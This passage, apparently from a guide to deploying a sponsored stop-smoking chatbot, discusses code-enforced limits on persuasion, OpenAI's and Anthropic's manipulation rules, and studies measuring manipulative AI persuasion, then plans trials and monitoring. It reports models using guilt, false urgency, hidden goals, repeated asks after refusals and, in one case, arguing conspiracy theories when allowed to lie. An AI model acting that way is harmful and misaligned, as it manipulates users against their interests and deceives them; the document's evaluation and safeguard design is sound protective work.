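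### Attempts and refusals

Wherever possible, the service should enforce its limits in ordinary code around the model. For example, a counter in the software can stop the chatbot after two attempts, without relying on the model to count them and follow an instruction to stop.

Weiyan Shi's charity chatbot shows why a counter is necessary. According to Al Anaissy and colleagues, it asked for a donation and, each time the user declined, asked again with a strategy it had not yet used. It stopped only when the user agreed or it had used all ten strategies, so someone could refuse nine times and still be asked a tenth.

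Repeated attempts can persuade more people. If each attempt persuaded 5% of the people who had refused so far, two attempts would persuade about 10% in total and ten would persuade about 40%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the easiest people to persuade would agree early. The later successes would also include more people who agreed just to end the conversation, and a smoker who books for that reason may well not answer when the adviser rings.

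The chatbot needs to distinguish objections from refusals. It can fairly answer an objection such as "I'd put on weight", but it should stop arguing immediately if the smoker refuses by saying "I don't want to talk about this". A smoker who says "Not now" to an offer of a booking has refused the booking but perhaps not the conversation. The service could allow one answer to each objection and no more than two invitations to book in a chat, with the second only if the smoker has shown new interest since the first.

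After a refusal, the software should switch to the instruction it uses for smokers who chose at the start not to be persuaded. If the smoker has an account, it should also save the refusal so that the chatbot doesn't resume persuading the next day. The software will sometimes mistake a joke or a complaint for a refusal and stop the discussion when the smoker wanted to continue. A button marked "Tell me more about quitting" lets the smoker restart it.

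### Other controls and their costs

| Control | Rule for the stop-smoking chatbot | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 80 words a reply, except for safety information | less detail, and probably less persuasion |
| Exit | a button always on screen that ends the chat at once | some smokers leave before hearing something useful |
| Human handover | a button as well as automatic triggers | advisers' time |
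| No selling | no prices, brands, discounts or links to shops | less convenience, and perhaps no sponsor |

The length limit will probably reduce persuasion the most, since an AI held to human debaters' length and speed lost about 4 of its 14 points. But a smoker can check two claims in a short reply more easily than ten in a long one, a benefit the persuasion figures don't measure. Al Anaissy and colleagues also advise against long or complicated chats. The limit must never cut off a warning about medication or a crisis number.

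The exit button should work without the model and show fixed text with the service's contact details. If the model writes the goodbye, it could add a "before you go".

Handover is the only one of these controls with a large running cost. If 80 out of 1,000 monthly chats need an adviser for 15 minutes each, the service pays for 20 hours of work a month. It could save money by making the button harder to find, but the smokers who gave up looking would include some of those who most needed a person.

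The ban on selling should cover links as well as words. Al Anaissy and colleagues would ban all links, including links to download apps, but this is stricter than necessary because a link to the study behind a claim helps the smoker check it. A reasonable compromise is to allow links only to sources and public services on a list that the sponsor can't edit.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

A service that rents its language model also depends on the rules the model's developer has trained it to follow. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. The version discussed here is from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on manipulation.

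OpenAI (2025) promises in its Model Spec not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. The Model Spec also forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. The stop-smoking chatbot raises a different issue, because the agenda belongs to the health service.

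The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its other system-level instructions, then those of the developer who builds the application, and then the user's. By default, a model should be objective and not try to persuade, but developers can override this. The health service may therefore instruct the model to argue for quitting. The gum maker could claim the same freedom to promote its gum, and would break OpenAI's rules only if the result amounted to manipulation or broke another fixed rule. OpenAI is stricter about its own ChatGPT, where third parties that customise it must not introduce omissions that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

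Another default conflicts with the disclosure card. Under the Model Spec, a model keeps the developer's instructions private and avoids confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its chatbot to use empathetic language when it refuses refunds and to keep that instruction secret. The approved reply tells the customer about the refund policy but not about the instruction to be empathetic. A chatbot might likewise refuse to answer a smoker who asked, "Were you told to recommend this gum?" The service should therefore state in its instructions that the chatbot may reveal its aim, its sponsor and its methods.

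Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), published in January, comes closer to the earlier standard for fair methods. It says Claude, the company's model, should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and may not exploit psychological weaknesses. A further test resembles the earlier question about openness. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses can customise Claude, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for example with false urgency. As written, this would rule out an invented deadline for the gum discount.

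Models don't always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, mainly by having each company's own models judge how well the answers followed the company's published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% and GPT-4.1 79%, though GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. Both models are now old, and Anthropic has since replaced the rules used in its part of the audit. But the newer Claude Opus 4.6 usually agreed to argue for conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues gave it permission to lie, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against deception.

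The health service should therefore treat the developer's rules as a backup to its own controls. The rules may block a false deadline that the service's classifier misses, but the service itself still has to count the chatbot's invitations to book, keep the exit button on screen and put an adviser on duty.

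## Testing the chatbot before release and watching it afterwards

Controls in the software can't show how smokers will react to the chatbot. The health service has to find out whether the chatbot uses methods it shouldn't (process harm) and what happens to the people who talk to it (outcome harm). Many tests cover only process harm, because testing for it requires only transcripts.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

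Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Google DeepMind, using its model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping aid that might leave them groggy and a slower, gentler one. In the finance studies, they divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the policy studies, they considered a national issue such as police use of facial recognition.

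The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate:** the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.
- **Hidden goal only:** the model had a hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention those tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- **Static cards:** people turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.

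To measure process harm, a second language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including guilt, exaggerated fear, false urgency and attacks on an out-group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate. It also found at least one in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation.

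As a stand-in for outcome harm, the researchers measured changes in belief and behaviour. A belief "flipped" if someone who had disagreed with the persuader crossed the midpoint of a 100-point scale. It "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People could then sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and could give up or risk part of their bonus payment. Each cell shows the percentage of people for the model told to manipulate, the model with only a hidden goal, and the cards, in that order:

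| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 56 / 55 / 47 | 49 / 42 / 17 | 59 / 50 / 58 |
| Belief flipped | 49 / 46 / 31 | 65 / 62 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 46 |
| Signed, or asked for an adviser | 40 / 39 / 34 | 20 / 19 / 17 | 21 / 21 / 20 |
| Gave up or risked money | 15 / 15 / 12 | 62 / 60 / 52 | 11 / 10 / 10 |

In finance, both versions of the model clearly beat the cards, except at getting people to ask for an adviser. In policy, they changed more beliefs and gained more signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the only significant gain over the cards was that the model told to manipulate flipped more beliefs. The model with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards.

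A health service shouldn't conclude that chatbots have little influence on health decisions. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. People also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to the supplied facts. A better health chatbot might be more persuasive. Indian participants were generally more willing to act on health and policy than British or American ones, so the service should test its chatbot on the people who will use it.

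These outcomes are only a rough measure of harm. Someone who changes their mind for a good reason has not been harmed, and the researchers could not ethically cause the "significant harm" needed for the EU's ban to apply.

### Why transcripts are not enough

In the policy studies, the model told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other version, but was not significantly more successful on any of the four outcomes. The extra manipulation may still have had an effect, since the 95% interval for petition signing runs from about 2 percentage points fewer signatures to 5 more. In health, the model told to manipulate did change more beliefs, but the researchers did not count cues there.

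Some cues may also work against the persuader. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear tended to produce less change, while those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the media tended to produce more. The researchers did not assign cues at random, so the chatbot may have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting.

Unreliable counting could hide a real link. The AI judge was right on 94.8% of clear cases but only 57.3% of a set of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult cases, its agreement with experts scored 0.15, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less.

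Other detectors do no better at predicting influence. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In most cases, the model was pursuing a hidden aim. They ran several published tests for manipulation on the transcripts. Scores for deception, unfairness and manipulative tactics barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.05 to 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness had a slightly higher correlation, 0.14. Models asked to predict each person's change directly reached correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but their typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale.

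Services still need to read transcripts, because a chatbot that tries to make a smoker feel guilty has treated her badly even if she ignores it. But finding few manipulative cues shows only that the chatbot rarely uses such tactics. The trial by Sabour and colleagues showed that a chatbot with a secret target can do a lot of harm while remaining polite.

### What cheaper tests miss

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers, so a service can run one in an afternoon. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to draw out six bad behaviours, such as favouring the developer's own products or pretending to be the user's friend. The 14 models tested showed the targeted behaviour 48% of the time on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These figures don't describe ordinary use today, because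 the prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour and all of the models are now old.

*DarkBench* could help the service choose between suppliers, but it takes one reply per prompt, so it can't detect pressure that builds up over a conversation. It also tests models without the instructions a company adds, so a model could pass the brand test and still promote the sponsor's gum once given the sponsor's instruction.

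Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whole conversations in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*. Their benchmark, PersuSafety, has 472 tasks with unethical goals and 100 with neutral ones, and language models play both sides for up to 15 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, but used more unethical tactics than the other models in those it accepted. This comparison is rough because each model was scored only on the tasks it accepted. Still, a service can't assume that a model will pursue good goals fairly just because it refuses unethical ones.

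The neutral tasks are closer to the smoking case. When the researchers told Claude about the other party's weaknesses, its score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28 out of 2. The service's tests should therefore include users who reveal a weakness, such as a smoker who mentions her frightened daughter. *CogManip* (2026) has a larger set of 1,000 conversations covering 15 manipulation strategies, again with simulated users and an AI judge. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, described in *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. It would suit the case of the smoker who has asked only for information, since any attempt to persuade her is a fault.

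Simulated users are useful for finding such faults, but they don't change their minds the way people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), eight models judged whether replies on a Reddit debating forum would change the original poster's view. Their judgments matched what had happened only slightly better than chance, and they underestimated emotional appeals. A story that would move a real smoker might therefore fail to move a simulated one. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) adds that simulations are unreliable unless they start from people's real opinions.

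Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that the choice of simulator can change which chatbot looks most persuasive. Simulated users can also distort the count of manipulative cues. In Google DeepMind's evaluation, the model told to manipulate used such cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users, about twice the rate with real people.

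The service should run its scripted tests on the finished chatbot, with the instruction and controls it will have on release. The service could write 100 difficult conversations, including a refusal, a pregnancy and a possible suicide risk, and run each one ten times because the model's replies vary. It should not release a chatbot to smokers if it fails these tests.

### A trial with smokers

The next step is a trial in which software randomly assigns adult smokers to one of three versions:

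1. a web page with the approved facts, common objections and answers
2. the health service's chatbot
3. the sponsored chatbot, with its full disclosure card

Comparing the first two shows the effect of conversation, and comparing the two chatbots shows the effect of the sponsor's money. The trial doesn't need a chatbot instructed to manipulate people, because nobody plans to release one.

The service should measure:

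- **Bookings:** the share of people who book a call with an adviser.
- **Poor choices:** the share who choose an aid that doesn't suit them. A clinician judges this from their medical answers, without knowing which version they used.
- **Methods:** the share of conversations in which trained reviewers find a false claim, a forbidden tactic or an argument made after a refusal.
- **Understanding:** the share who can say what the chatbot wanted, who paid for it and what the alternatives to gum are.
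- **Quitting and regret:** who is not smoking after six months, confirmed by a breath test, and who wishes they had chosen differently.

The number of people needed in each group depends on the two percentages the trial has to tell apart, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

About 20% of the people who read health cards in Google DeepMind's studies asked for an adviser, which is a reasonable starting guess for bookings. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, the trial needs about 1,090 people per group (7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025). The factor 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because there are two main comparisons, each needs a stricter threshold, which raises the number to about 1,320 per group. To allow for dropouts, the service should recruit 1,500 per group, or 4,500 across the three groups.

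This is too few people to show whether the service helps more smokers quit, which is the most important question. If 5% of smokers would quit without the service, the test would need more than 8,000 people per group to detect a rise to 6%.

The service should also decide in advance how large an increase in poor choices it would accept from the sponsored chatbot, and release it only if the whole range within the margin of error lies below that limit. Finding "no significant difference" from the unsponsored version is not enough. Suppose the sponsored version leads to poor choices 1 percentage point more often, with a margin of error of 3 points. The difference is not significant, but the true increase could be 4 points, or 4,000 more poor choices among 100,000 users. Testing against a limit of 2 points would take about 6,300 people per group.

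The stopping rule should also be written down before the trial begins. The service pauses a chatbot the same day if it misses a possible suicide risk or gives advice that could seriously injure someone. An independent committee compares the groups once, when each has 750 people. It ends the sponsored part if poor choices are more common there than with the unsponsored chatbot (p < 0.005), which would take a gap of nearly 6 percentage points. The committee does not stop the trial early even if bookings look good, because checking five times at the usual 5% threshold would raise the risk of a false success to about 14%.

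### Ethical review and debriefing

An ethics committee that does not answer to the chatbot's team should approve the trial before anyone is recruited. Google DeepMind used an internal committee chaired by independent academics. Its participants finished by watching a video, reading an explanation and taking a compulsory quiz to check that they understood what had been invented. Shen and colleagues also had ethical approval, avoided dangerous topics and revealed the hidden aim at the end. Their participants had at least agreed to take part in a study, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment.

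The smoking trial needs much less deception than these studies. The researchers can tell participants from the start that they may get a page or a chatbot, that one version has a sponsor, and that the study will compare participants' choices. Anyone who gets the sponsored version sees its disclosure card, as real users would.

Deciding whom to screen out is harder. Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might have made the study distressing. That protected them, but a smoking trial that did the same would not show how the chatbot affects the smokers most at risk. The service could first ask clinicians to test the chatbot by playing the part of these smokers, then invite a few at-risk smokers to use it with an adviser present.

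The debriefing should explain how the versions differed, correct any false claim the chatbot made and offer every participant a call with an adviser. The service should refund any gum participants bought during the trial and no longer want. It should then ask participants again which aid they would choose. If the sponsored group still makes more poor choices, the debriefing has not undone the harm.

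### Watching for rare harms

Some problems are too rare for a trial to find. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. If the smoking chatbot held 1,000 chats a month and had a fault that appeared in one chat in 1,000 on average, there would be a 37% chance of the fault not appearing in a given month.

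The service therefore needs logs, and the disclosure card should state who may read them and when the service deletes them. Each log should record the versions of the model, the instruction and the approved arguments, so that staff can reproduce a bad reply. The software can still count refusals, exits and handovers for smokers who refuse to have their words stored.

Reviewers should read a random sample of chats as well as those the software flags, because the flagged chats alone would leave out any forbidden tactics the software missed. If reviewers read 300 random chats and find no forbidden tactic, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all chats contain one.

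### Complaints and later regret

A complaint button should be on screen throughout the chat, and a person should answer each complaint. But users won't complain about tactics they don't notice, and satisfaction scores can be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion than to conversations in general.

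They also found users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, but they could see this only when someone mentioned it later in the same chat. A smoker who regrets buying gum is unlikely to reopen the chat to say so. The service should ask her permission to contact her after a week and after six months, then ask what she bought, whether she would buy it again and whether she felt pressured. It should ask people who used the web page the same questions. Many attempts to quit fail, and some regret will be about the failure rather than the chatbot.

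### Effects on small groups

Overall failure rates, like average ratings, can hide harm to a few people. If the chatbot gives unsafe advice to 2% of 950 ordinary users and to 20% of 50 pregnant users, the overall rate is only 2.9%. A chatbot's influence can also vary widely between users. Moore and colleagues tracked people's beliefs after each message from a chatbot and found that about half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted.

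The service should therefore check results separately for pregnant smokers, people with mental illness, people who write in a second language and any other group its advisers worry about. It can use what users mention in the chat and any extra details volunteers agree to share, without asking everyone for sensitive information. Some groups' results will look bad by chance, so the service should read a group's conversations before drawing conclusions from a bad figure.

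### When to withdraw the chatbot

The service should agree on its triggers before release, when nobody yet has good booking figures to defend. The numbers here are suggestions:

| What the service finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| One reply that seriously endangered someone | switches the chatbot off that day and contacts the user if it can |
| One chat in which persuasion continued after a clear refusal | switches to information only until it has fixed the fault |
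| A forbidden tactic or false claim in more than 1% of randomly sampled chats | stops all persuasion and repeats the scripted tests |
| More poor choices with the sponsored version than the trial's limit allowed | ends the sponsorship |
| A new model, instruction or sponsor's contract | keeps the old version running until the new one passes the tests |
| No more people quitting than with the web page, in a trial large enough to tell | replaces the chatbot with the page |

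A named clinician whose budget does not depend on bookings should make the decision, and the sponsor should have no say in it. The web page and the advisers' phone number should always be ready to replace the chatbot, because a service with no alternative will be tempted to leave a faulty chatbot running.
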